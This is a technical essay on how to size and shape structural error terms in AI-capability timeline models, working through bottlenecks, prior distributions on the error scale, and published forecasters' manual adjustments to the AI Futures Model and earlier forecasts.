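Researchers need compute for experiments because they test ideas by training trial models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how well additional research labour can replace additional compute. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing compute needs of experiments at the scale of the largest models, they are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without a proportional increase in compute. The data were limited, but the reversal is a clear example of structural uncertainty because one change to the equations affects the result more than any range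 of values within either version. Kwa's equation lies between the two, and Kwa notes that this simplification, unlike the others in the model, makes the forecast earlier.

A shortage of experiment compute would slow algorithmic progress, so it belongs in the growth rate. If the shortage halved software's contribution of 0.7 OOM a year, total growth would fall from 1.1 to 0.75 OOM a year, so m would be about 0.68. If growth stayed lower by the same proportion after the third year, the milestone would arrive after 4.8 years.

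Scarce data is harder to place. Cunningham and colleagues report a disagreement about whether it will be a bottleneck at all, since Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress makes data go further. If a shortage does come, its placement depends on the mechanism:

- A general shortage of good text and code would lower the growth rate from the date it began to bite.
- Companies might make up the shortage by generating data with AI, which Davidson and Houlden say could take significant compute. Spending half of all training compute this way would be a one-off loss of 0.3 OOM. That equals an error of 0.3 OOM in the requirement and delays the base case by just over three months.
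- The milestone might need records that nobody has collected, such as complete histories of year-long engineering projects. Waiting for people to produce them would be a delay.

A modeller who writes only "data" beside an error term has therefore not yet said enough to choose its size.

Retraining adds a more predictable delay, because a company has to train a new system before it benefits fully from better algorithms. If training takes four months, the base case arrives after 3.06 years, and effective compute grows by a further 0.34 OOM during those four months. If AI had sped up progress tenfold, effective compute would grow by 3.4 OOM in the same period.

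Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining time in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which simulates the period after AI has fully automated AI research. They assumed that companies would use some of their software gains to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. By their rough estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles, and retraining raises that to six. The probability of fitting at least three years of progress into one hardly changed, at 57% with retraining and 56% without. This result assumes that companies can keep shortening their training runs. A minimum training time would slow the fastest simulated runs much more.

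Serial steps in research also set a minimum time. Davidson and Houlden's equations give diminishing returns to researchers who work in parallel, and with one exponent they use as an example, ten times as much research labour only doubles the pace. An exponent can slow progress, but it cannot represent a month-long experiment that must finish before the next can be designed. If the milestone requires a chain of such experiments, it arrives on the model's date or when the chain ends, whichever is later. In the base case, a chain of 24 month-long experiments starting today does not change the milestone's date, but a chain of 48 delays it until four years from now. Serial steps therefore matter most in runs where everything else goes quickly.

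Some omitted factors first speed progress up and then slow it down. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute. Even if AI cut one process's compute use to zero, the total would only halve, a gain of 0.3 OOM, and further progress would depend on the other process. A constant multiplier can't describe this pattern, so the modeller needs a multiplier that starts above 1 and later falls.

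### Omissions that would speed progress up

The error term should allow for errors in both directions, even though most of the factors above cause delay. In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant after full automation, which they call an obviously conservative assumption. They also leave out both a radical new paradigm and the exhaustion of the current one, and conclude that their simulations underestimate the probability of extreme outcomes in both directions.

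Automated hardware research is another omission of this kind. AI that designed better chips or sped up their production would make compute grow faster, but the AI Futures Model leaves this out and Kwa's model takes compute from a fixed schedule. Cunningham and colleagues add economic feedback, in which more capable AI earns more revenue to pay for more compute and data. They say this is already happening at individual companies.

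Both factors would make m greater than 1, but probably not straight away, because new chips take time to design, manufacture and install. For a milestone less than three years away, their effect may come too late to matter much. Even an immediate 25% speed-up would bring the base case forward by only about seven months, compared with the 17-month delay from a 25% slowdown. For later milestones, the same omissions could outweigh several of the bottlenecks. A sudden advance in algorithms is instead a one-off gain in effective compute, equivalent to a negative δ.

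### Modelling one omission: a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show how much a single omitted factor can change a forecast. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months. Compute also grew exponentially over that period, so a forecaster who simply extends the time-horizon trend assumes, in effect, that compute will keep growing as fast as before. Their model removes this assumption with two equations:

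Y = F(A × C)

A′ ∝ E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. F is an unspecified function from effective compute to time horizon, A′ is the rate at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The second equation resembles Kwa's software equation without the labour factor, and β has the same role in both. The exponent λ sets how strongly experiments affect progress.

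Dividing the second equation by A shows that the percentage growth of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That growth is steady only if E^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, so algorithmic efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both parts of effective compute then depend on the growth of the total. Finally, because time horizon and compute each grew at a constant rate, F must have turned a given percentage rise in effective compute into a constant percentage rise in time horizon. The result is:

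growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

The paper tests the last step on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with some levelling off at the top. The paper describes this evidence as consistent with its theory but not decisive.

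The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press, and holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Compute growth slows from about 2028. AI is then forecast to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the simple extrapolation's 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after growth has slowed, which is also why an extra OOM adds so much time in the base case.

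The model assumes that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, so extra research labour, whether from people or AI, makes no difference. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software at a runaway pace without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the model is accurate only while compute is the main constraint. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%. This result eases the concern about human labour but does not cover AI labour, which could grow much faster than a company's staff.

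Evidence from 2026 suggests the assumption is becoming less safe. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without extra inputs if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, and they see signs that it is rising. The seven-year figure is therefore best read as the effect of a compute slowdown if AI labour does not make up for it. A modeller who adopts these equations still needs an error term in the growth rate for AI labour, leaning towards faster progress.

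The study also contains an error in the other direction. If each further increase in compute yields a smaller gain in time horizon, as the levelling off may indicate, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

### Avoiding double counting

Once a modeller has built a bottleneck into the equations, leaving the error term unchanged counts that bottleneck twice. Suppose a modeller starts with constant growth of 1.1 OOM a year and a gap of 5 OOM, then multiplies growth by 0.75 to allow for a future compute slowdown. This moves the milestone from 4.5 years away to 6.1. The modeller then replaces constant growth with the base case's schedule, which already includes the slowdown. The schedule alone gives 5.8 years, close to the earlier 6.1. Keeping the multiplier as well gives 8.6 years, so double-counting the slowdown adds almost three years.

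Researchers in other fields expect the term to shrink as their models improve. *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation* (2010), which compares a simulation called GALFORM with the real universe, says that the discrepancy will become smaller as modellers approximate less. In the exercise model of Strong and colleagues, rewriting the weakest formula narrowed the 95% range by almost two thirds and also moved the average. Improving a timeline model can have both effects. If a forecaster centred the term on a delay to account for a particular bottleneck, and later adds that bottleneck to the model, they have to remove the delay from the term as well as the extra width.

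Modelling a bottleneck explicitly should usually shrink the error term by less than one might expect, because the variances of independent errors add up but their standard deviations do not. If an error in the requirement has a standard deviation of 1 OOM and one bottleneck accounts for half of the variance, removing that bottleneck's contribution leaves a standard deviation of 0.71 OOM, not 0.5. The equations added to model the bottleneck will also have errors. Whitfill and colleagues modelled the compute slowdown explicitly, yet the delay for week-long tasks more than tripled when they changed the shape of one function.

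Borrowed inputs can also cause double counting. A company's projection of its own compute may already allow for shortages of electricity or money, and a modeller who doesn't know this may add an error term for the same shortages. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, warn against losing information about a model's assumptions and uncertainty when its output becomes another model's input.

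A modeller cannot copy an error term unchanged from one timeline model to another, because the models omit different factors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes tasks that only humans can do but explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiment compute. The compute-slowdown model includes those bottlenecks but leaves out the human-only tasks. An error term suited to one model would, in the other, cover a factor already in the equations and miss the omitted one.

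## How the prior scale changes the forecast

The prior scale, σ, represents how large a modeller expects the structural error to be. (The logistic function in Kwa's equations uses the same symbol but is unrelated.) The effect of σ depends on how uncertain the forecast already was, so the base case now needs a distribution for the gap instead of a single value of 3 OOM. Suppose parameter uncertainty gives the gap a normal distribution with a mean of 3 OOM and a standard deviation of 0.8 OOM, and the modeller then adds an independent structural error to the requirement. The growth schedule is the same as before.

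### An error that can go either way

The simplest choice is a normal error with a mean of zero, which makes an underestimate of the requirement as likely as an overestimate. Since the variances add up, the standard deviation of the gap becomes

total standard deviation = √(0.8² + σ²)

With σ at 2 OOM, the total standard deviation is 2.15 OOM. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. At that percentile, the gap is 5.76 OOM, which closes in 7.10 years in the base case.

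| σ (OOM) | Total standard deviation (OOM) | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Chance of more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.73 | 4.21 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 2.73 | 4.52 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 2.73 | 5.24 | 12% |
| 2 | 2.15 | 0.22 | 2.73 | 7.10 | 24% |

The median stays at 2.73 years because a symmetric error leaves half of the simulated gaps below 3 OOM and half above, and a larger gap always means a later arrival. The average rises from 2.87 years without the term to 3.27 years at σ = 2, because adding an OOM to the gap delays arrival by more than removing one brings it forward. For the same reason, the late end of the range moves further than the early end. Raising σ from 0 to 1 moves the 10th and 90th percentiles of the gap outward by 0.62 OOM each, which makes the early date seven months earlier and the late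 date a year later. A forecaster who published only the median would give the same date for every σ in the table, even though the chance of waiting more than five years rises eightfold.

A small σ makes almost no difference, because squaring shrinks the contribution of the smaller source of uncertainty. A σ of 0.2 OOM widens the total by 3%, and one of 0.5 OOM widens it by 18%. When σ reaches 0.8 OOM, it equals the parameter uncertainty and the total is 41% wider. Well above that point, the error term accounts for most of the total. At σ = 2, a modeller who learned the exact parameter values would narrow the total only from 2.15 to 2 OOM. In this example, it hardly matters whether σ is 0.1 or 0.3, but raising σ from 1 to 2 doubles the chance of a wait of more than five years.

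### Arrival dates in the past

At σ = 2, about 8% of the probability falls on gaps below zero, compared with 1% at σ = 1. In those runs the milestone has already arrived, which the modeller knows to be false. Modellers usually correct this by truncation, discarding the impossible runs and rescaling the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. At σ = 2, truncation moves the median to about 2.9 years and the 10th percentile from 0.22 to 0.89 years. The chance that the gap exceeds five years rises from 24% to 26%. Once a symmetric error is wide enough to put probability on gaps below zero, truncating it therefore shifts the median later.

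Cotra faced the same problem in 2020, because some of the biological anchors gave probability to training runs that companies could already afford. Cotra set the probability to about zero below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the amount DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Above that level, Cotra gradually weakened the correction, ending it at 10²⁷ FLOP. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train, so Cotra reasoned that if a somewhat larger run could have produced transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it, or at least built systems with a massive economic impact along the way.

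The same argument suggests cutting off the prior gradually in the base case, because if the milestone were less than one OOM away, its precursors would probably be obvious. If gaps below zero get no weight, gaps above 1 OOM get full weight, and the weight rises linearly in between, the median at σ = 2 becomes 3.1 years.

Epoch AI's update of the Direct Approach was also gradual. It treated the arrival of transformative AI as a chance event that becomes more likely as training runs grow, and accounted for how long companies had been training at each scale: eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. The absence of transformative AI at a scale companies have only just reached is weaker evidence that the scale is insufficient, since they have had little time to succeed with it.

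The amount of probability a modeller has to discard is also evidence about the model's assumptions. Cotra's correction removed about 30% of the distribution for the anchor based on computation in a human lifetime, and Cotra counted this against the anchor when weighting it. The equivalent evidence about σ is weak. A forecaster who initially gave σ = 1 and σ = 2 equal probability would favour σ = 1 by only 52% to 48% after ruling out arrival dates that have already passed.

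A modeller can avoid the flaw by multiplying the gap by an uncertain positive factor instead of adding an error to it. Suppose the gap is fixed at 3 OOM before this adjustment, and the factor has a median of 1 and usually falls between 0.5 and 2 (formally, its logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of log 2). The 10th and 90th percentiles are then 1.1 and 9.7 years, the median is still 2.73 years, and no run puts arrival in the past. But this version assumes that a very small gap is unlikely, giving a gap of less than 0.3 OOM a probability of only 0.05%. Truncation is the better choice for someone who takes the possibility of an imminent arrival seriously.

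### Errors in one direction

If the modeller believes that the equations leave out only bottlenecks, the error should never be negative. The modeller can then use a half-normal prior, which is a normal distribution centred on zero with its negative half folded onto the positive side. The comparison below fixes the gap at 3 OOM to isolate the effect of the fold.

| σ (OOM) | Median, symmetric error (years) | Median, bottlenecks only (years) | More than five years, symmetric | More than five years, bottlenecks only |
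|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 3.06 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2.73 | 3.62 | 7% | 13% |
| 2 | 2.73 | 4.75 | 23% | 45% |

Folding the error so that it can only delay arrival doubles the chance of a long wait and rules out any arrival before 2.73 years. Restoring the parameter uncertainty of 0.8 OOM allows earlier arrivals again but barely changes the median, which becomes 3.77 years at σ = 1. An error that allowed only speed-ups would have a median of 2.11 years at the same σ. The choice of sign alone can therefore move the median by a year and a half, so that choice needs its own justification.

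One argument for delay is that building AI takes many steps, and a model that omits a necessary step will predict AI too early. Eli Lifland gave a version of this argument in *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's post introducing the model. With Lifland's parameters, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, but Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes and for possible data bottlenecks. The group's previous model was a precedent for this adjustment. It had put a similar milestone in December 2028, while Lifland, who distrusted it, forecast 2030, which by the end of 2025 looked closer to the truth. The old model contained errors that shortened its timelines, such as not properly accounting for diminishing returns to software research.

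Lifland judged the old forecast against a newer model and more recent evidence, before the milestone had arrived, so this precedent is weaker than it looks. Within three months of publishing the December model, the AI Futures Project had shifted back towards earlier dates. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster raised the probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

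The argument for speed-ups is that a model usually describes one route to the milestone, and researchers may find a shorter one. The Direct Approach gives only an upper bound on the requirement, so to allow for this, Epoch AI multiplied the logarithmic distance between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP by 5/7. A requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. The same adjustment to the base case would cut the gap from 3 to 2.1 OOM and bring arrival forward by nine months.

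A model that is deliberately cautious elsewhere also needs a correction towards earlier dates. In Kwa's model for METR, for example, the automated share never reaches 100%. Adding a term that covers only bottlenecks to such a model would add a second cautious assumption to the first.

A symmetric error suits a forecaster who finds both arguments plausible. In the same AI Futures Project post, Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance that artificial general intelligence arrives by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it still doesn't exist in 2050. The record of older models gives some support for allowing speed-ups. According to the post, Davidson's model originally forecast artificial general intelligence in 2040, but gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with recent data. However, most of that change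 came from compute and algorithms improving faster than Davidson had expected. Those are errors in the inputs, so they are weaker evidence of which way the equations are wrong.

The sign of the error therefore depends on whether a particular model is more likely to omit necessary steps or shorter routes. Few forecasters would be certain enough of the answer to exclude either sign. The half-normal error with σ = 1 has a mean of 0.8 OOM and a standard deviation of 0.6 OOM. A normal error with the same two values gives a similar median, 3.83 years, but leaves a 9% chance that the omissions speed progress up. It also has separate parameters for the expected delay and the uncertainty about it, so a critic can dispute one without the other.

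### How much probability goes to large errors

Two error terms can have the same scale and still differ greatly in how often they produce extreme values. A normal distribution makes large errors very rare. The Student t distribution has heavier tails, meaning more probability far from the centre, and a number called its degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are. With one degree of freedom it becomes the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no average or standard deviation. For these distributions, the scale measures the width of the central peak.

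| Distribution of the error | Chance of exceeding four scale units | The same, after matching the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Cauchy | 7.8% | 5.3% |

The last column shows the t and Cauchy distributions narrowed so that the middle half of their probability covers the same range as the normal's. This hardly shrinks the differences, so they come from the tails. If the scale is 1 OOM, an error above four units means that the milestone needs over 10,000 times the effective compute the modeller estimated, which would take more than 9.2 years in the base case. The probability of this is about 1 in 30,000 with a normal error and 1 in 13 with a Cauchy error. The Cauchy error also has a 10% chance of putting the arrival in the past, compared with 0.1% for the normal, so truncation matters more with heavy tails.

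Errors in scientific measurements support using a distribution with heavier tails than the normal. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined stated uncertainty. If the errors were normal and the stated uncertainties correct, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times that uncertainty. The actual share ranged from 0.7% for the properties of stable particles to 12% for the laboratory comparisons. A t distribution with about two or three degrees of freedom fit the data reasonably well.

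Bailey attributes many large disagreements to influences that nobody had thought of. At the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, for instance, current leaking from a local railway affected measurements of a particle's mass for years before physicists traced the cause. Such influences resemble structural errors, although measuring is a different task from forecasting. Physicists can look for hidden errors by repeating a measurement under changed conditions, but timeline modellers cannot rerun the arrival of a milestone, so thin tails are harder to justify for timelines than for physics.

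Published models can have even thinner tails. Kwa draws every parameter in the METR model from a triangular distribution, which rises to a peak and falls to zero at fixed limits. Kwa's automation and research exponents come from transformed draws, but these also have limits. The difficulty exponent β, for example, can never exceed 1. Kwa found that arrival after 2036 required both a high β and slow automation. The model draws the two independently, so few runs combine them. A heavy-tailed error term would make such late dates more likely without requiring two parameters to be extreme at once.

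### A prior on σ itself

A modeller who is unsure of σ can give it a prior too. Each simulated run then draws a value of σ, draws an error of that scale, and calculates the arrival date. The occasional large σ produces very large errors, so the overall distribution has heavier tails even if the error is normal for any given σ.

Technology forecasts show the same effect. Farmer and Lafond had to estimate each technology's volatility from short records. With only m past yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated volatility, is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times what it would be if the volatility were known. For five changes, that factor is 2. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) therefore compares forecast errors, measured in those units, with a Student t distribution.

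In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) examined priors for a similar quantity. The main example used experiments on coaching for an admissions test in eight American schools. Coaching had a different effect in each school, and σ was the standard deviation of those effects. Many statisticians gave σ² an inverse-gamma prior, which is mathematically convenient. They set both of its parameters to the same small number, ε, hoping the prior would then have little influence.

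Gelman showed that this hope was mistaken. A prior of this kind gives roughly equal probability to every tenfold range of σ above a floor that depends on ε, so lowering ε extends the prior to ever smaller values. Data cannot rule these values out, because they can never rule out a σ of zero. If a timeline modeller used this prior and excluded values of σ above 10 OOM, 17% of the remaining probability would fall below 0.1 OOM with ε at 0.001, and 48% would with ε at 0.000001. Structural error hardly matters when σ is that small. Without the upper limit, about 99% of the probability would lie above 10 OOM with ε at 0.001. A larger ε makes the prior too narrow. With ε at 1, the prior concentrated σ between 0.5 and 5 points on the test's scale, and Gelman's results for the eight schools closely matched the prior instead of reflecting the data.

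Gelman recommended starting with a half-Cauchy prior, the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, when there are few groups. It is highest at zero and declines gently, so it allows small values and still lets strong data favour large ones. When Gelman used only three of the schools, a uniform prior led to results that included unreasonably high values of σ. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most of them.

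Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, also supported the half-Cauchy as a default. They objected that an inverse-gamma prior falls to zero at σ = 0 and so pushes estimates away from small values that the data allow. They added that there was "no iron-clad reason" to prefer the half-Cauchy to related priors, and that a researcher's own knowledge could justify a different choice. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors in most settings. However, the inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that generally contained the true value about as often.

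These recommendations assume that data will correct the prior. Gelman noted that with only one or two groups, a uniform prior on σ does not even produce a valid posterior, and that data from so few groups can hardly settle the matter. A timeline modeller has no observed arrivals at all, so the prior on σ passes almost unchanged into the forecast. In the base case, with the gap's parameter uncertainty included and past arrivals left in, the results are:

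| Treatment of σ | Chance of more than five years | Chance of more than ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 OOM | 12% | 0.02% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 OOM | 10% | 0.3% |
| Half-Cauchy prior, scale 1 OOM | 17% | 6% |

The half-Cauchy prior gives σ a 6% chance of exceeding 10 OOM, and there are no data to rule out those values. Polson and Scott show that this prior gives the error itself Cauchy-like tails. A half-normal prior, or a half-t with several degrees of freedom, is therefore easier to defend for timelines unless the modeller believes that billionfold errors are plausible.

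A uniform prior over a wide range would be worse. According to a guide from the statistical software project Stan, a supposedly uninformative prior influences the result more when data are scarcer. If the modeller fixed the gap at 3 OOM and treated every σ from 0 to 10 OOM as equally likely, the forecast would give a 23% chance that the milestone had already arrived and a 32% chance that it was more than five years away.

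The meaning of the default scale of 1 that software guides suggest also depends on the unit. A reply in the forum discussion *Prior recommendation for scale parameters in hierarchical models too strong?* explains that these defaults assume parameters of roughly unit size. If a modeller measured the gap in doublings and set σ to 1, the error would be 0.3 OOM and the chance of more than five years would be 4% instead of 12%. The scale therefore has to come from judgement or past errors in the chosen unit.

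Gelman treats any such prior as provisional. If the results make no sense, the modeller has left out some prior knowledge and should revise the prior to include it. A timeline modeller can follow this advice and still fix σ before testing the forecast if the revision is based on facts already known, such as that the milestone has not yet arrived, rather than on a preferred date.

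## Choosing the scale from judgement and past errors

There are no observed arrivals from which to estimate σ, so a timeline modeller has to rely on judgement and the errors of earlier forecasts. Forecasters already use this judgement when they adjust a model's output by hand, and some publish the size of each adjustment and their reasons for it. Most of these adjustments roughly correspond to an error in the requirement, an error in the growth rate, a delay or a block. This matching is an interpretation, because the forecasters adjusted dates and probabilities without naming any error term.

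### Adjustments by hand

In December 2025, Lifland moved the AI Futures Model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085. These changes allowed for unknown mistakes and for data bottlenecks. The allowance for unknown mistakes was smaller than for the group's previous model because the new one had been tested more. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the equations implicitly assume that progress on data keeps pace with algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little, at least if AI-generated data proved hard to rely on.

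An uncertain factor that multiplies the waiting time describes this adjustment better than a fixed delay, because the median moved by a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years. Counting from the end of 2025, the median wait rose from about 5 years to 6.5, a factor of 1.3, and the wait at the 90th percentile rose from about 36 years to 59, a factor of 1.6. If the logarithm of the wait has a normal distribution, its standard deviation is ln(36 ÷ 5) ÷ 1.28 = 1.54 in the model and ln(59 ÷ 6.5) ÷ 1.28 = 1.72 after the adjustment. If the adjustment is independent of the model's own uncertainty, the variances add, so the adjustment has a standard deviation of √(1.72² − 1.54²) = 0.77, which is a factor of about 2 in either direction. The fit is worse at the early end, where the adjusted distribution would put Lifland's 10th percentile in September 2026, but Lifland gave mid-2027. The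 implied error is therefore more skewed towards delay than a symmetric term would be.

Kokotajlo pushed every date in the model back by a year, which moved the median for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030, and then widened both tails. In the base case, a one-year delay is equivalent to an error of 0.7 OOM in the requirement. Kokotajlo's intuition favoured earlier dates than the model's, but Kokotajlo chose the later median to be cautious. Kokotajlo found it especially plausible that current AI is limited by not continuing to learn after training and by needing far more data than people do. The equations do not include either limitation as a separate quantity.

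Halstead's adjustments, which Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026, are easier to translate. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Suppose that something outside the model blocks the milestone with probability p, and that the model is otherwise right. Then

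(1 − p) × 70% = 60%, so p = 14%

(1 − p) × 90% = 80%, so p = 11%

The two cuts are thus roughly equivalent to an 11 to 14% chance that something outside the model delays the Automated Coder past 2035. A fixed delay would not reproduce both cuts. Between 2030 and 2035 the model's probability rises by only about 4 percentage points a year, so lowering the 2035 figure by ten points requires a delay of at least two and a half years. Before 2030 the probability rises by about 20 points a year, so the same delay would lower the 2030 figure by around 50 points.

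The block is not permanent, because Halstead's 90th percentile is January 2050. The block is also a net figure. Halstead weighed some evidence for earlier dates, including preliminary results in which a recent AI system matched human experts at research taste, against unknown factors and the possibility that alignment and sound reasoning improve more slowly than technical skill.

Two further adjustments concern takeoff, the time from the Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI). Halstead applied a six-month minimum to each simulated takeoff with 25% probability, to allow for serial bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Halstead also capped each takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability, because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. A two-month takeoff therefore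 becomes six months in a quarter of cases, for an average of three months. An eight-year takeoff becomes two years in a quarter of cases and five years in another quarter, for an average of 5.75 years.

An independent error always widens a forecast, but these rules pull in both ends because the correction depends on the model's output. To reproduce them, a modeller would need a positive error in the fastest runs and a negative one in the slowest. Lifland's December adjustments also went in different directions at different milestones. They delayed the Automated Coder but raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of it from 43% to 60%, partly because of the same omitted hardware automation. The effect of an omission can therefore change direction from one stage of the forecast to the next.

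Epoch AI's 5/7 scaling of the Direct Approach's compute requirements shifts their distribution towards lower values and also narrows it, so a standard deviation of 2.8 orders of magnitude becomes 2. The same forecast includes a multiplier that closely resembles an error term in the growth rate. Epoch AI had measured algorithmic progress in computer vision and needed to apply the result to systems that could transform the economy, so it polled its staff for a multiplier. The median is 0.66 and the 80% interval runs from about 0.36 to 1.24, which means the staff thought progress would probably be slower than in computer vision but left a 20% chance that it would be faster. The multiplier adjusts for the change of field rather than for a missing mechanism, but a modeller could use a poll to estimate a structural error in the same way.

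### One model, three forecasts

By August 2026, three forecasters were using the AI Futures Model with their own parameter values and their own adjustments. They all forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, so their error terms need not cover deliberate slowdowns. These were their dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
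|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Counting from the date of publication, Lifland's median wait is less than three times Kokotajlo's, but his 90th-percentile wait is 12 times Kokotajlo's. The two use the same equations and largely agree about the middle of the forecast, but they disagree much more about the late tail, where the scale of the error matters most. Some of the difference comes from parameter values, so the table doesn't isolate their views on structural error.

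Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident than the model because three ways of setting the requirement, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three versions share the rest of the model and the same person chose the parameters for each. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

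### How far earlier forecasts have moved

Nobody can yet check such judgements by comparing old forecasts of the milestones with what happened. The best available substitute is to compare each forecast with a later one, or with the pace of progress since. In the table, a factor below 1 means the wait now looks shorter than the forecaster expected.

| Forecast | Original date | Later comparison | Factor applied to the wait |
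|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | About 2030 | 0.33 |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2040 | About 2030 | 0.41 |
| AI Futures Project's earlier model, April 2025 | January 2027 | December 2031 | 3.8 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Mid-2032 | January 2030 | 0.62 |
| *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | Progress through 2027 | 75% of the expected pace | 1.3 |

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) judged that the premises of Cotra's forecast had held up impressively but that its conclusion was 20 years too late. The 20-year figure assumes that the AI Cotra forecast will arrive around 2030, which is still a forecast. One reader blamed a single input, the rate of algorithmic progress, but also suggested that if Cotra had got that rate right, social pressure might have led to changes in other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. Better equations would not remove an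 error of that kind, because it would be in the forecaster's judgement.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 rerun of Davidson's model that moved its central date from 2040 to about 2030. The rerun raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year. It also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on an estimate that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The new growth rate alone would have moved the date to late 2034, and the new requirement alone would have moved it to 2032.

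As error terms, these are a growth multiplier of 2.7 and an error of −3.7 OOM in the requirement. Both are parameter errors, but they are still relevant to σ. The requirement was a judgement about a process that nobody understood well, and a modeller who misjudged it by almost 4 OOM has reason to doubt narrower judgements about what the equations omit.

**The AI Futures Project's models.** The change in forecast between this group's two models is the most informative case, because the group broke it down by cause. With comparable settings, the old model put the date for a superhuman coder at January 2027, and the new one put it at December 2031. (A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder.) About one of the five years came from new parameter estimates, and another from slower projected growth in compute and staff. Two more came from a smaller effect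 of partial automation on research, and the last from including compute for experiments. Changes to the model's equations and code account for about three of the five years. In the base case, a three-year delay equals an error of 1.9 OOM in the requirement. Part of the change corrected a programming bug. An error term has to cover bugs too, because they can make a model's output wrong even when its parameter values are right.

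The size of this error is still unclear. When the group published the new model, the old model's forecast looked five years too early. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was only ten months later than the old model's date, and Lifland's was three years later.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, with predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90%. Used as growth multipliers in the base case, the lowest and highest of these figures (0.65 and 0.9) put the milestone after 5.2 and 3.1 years, respectively.

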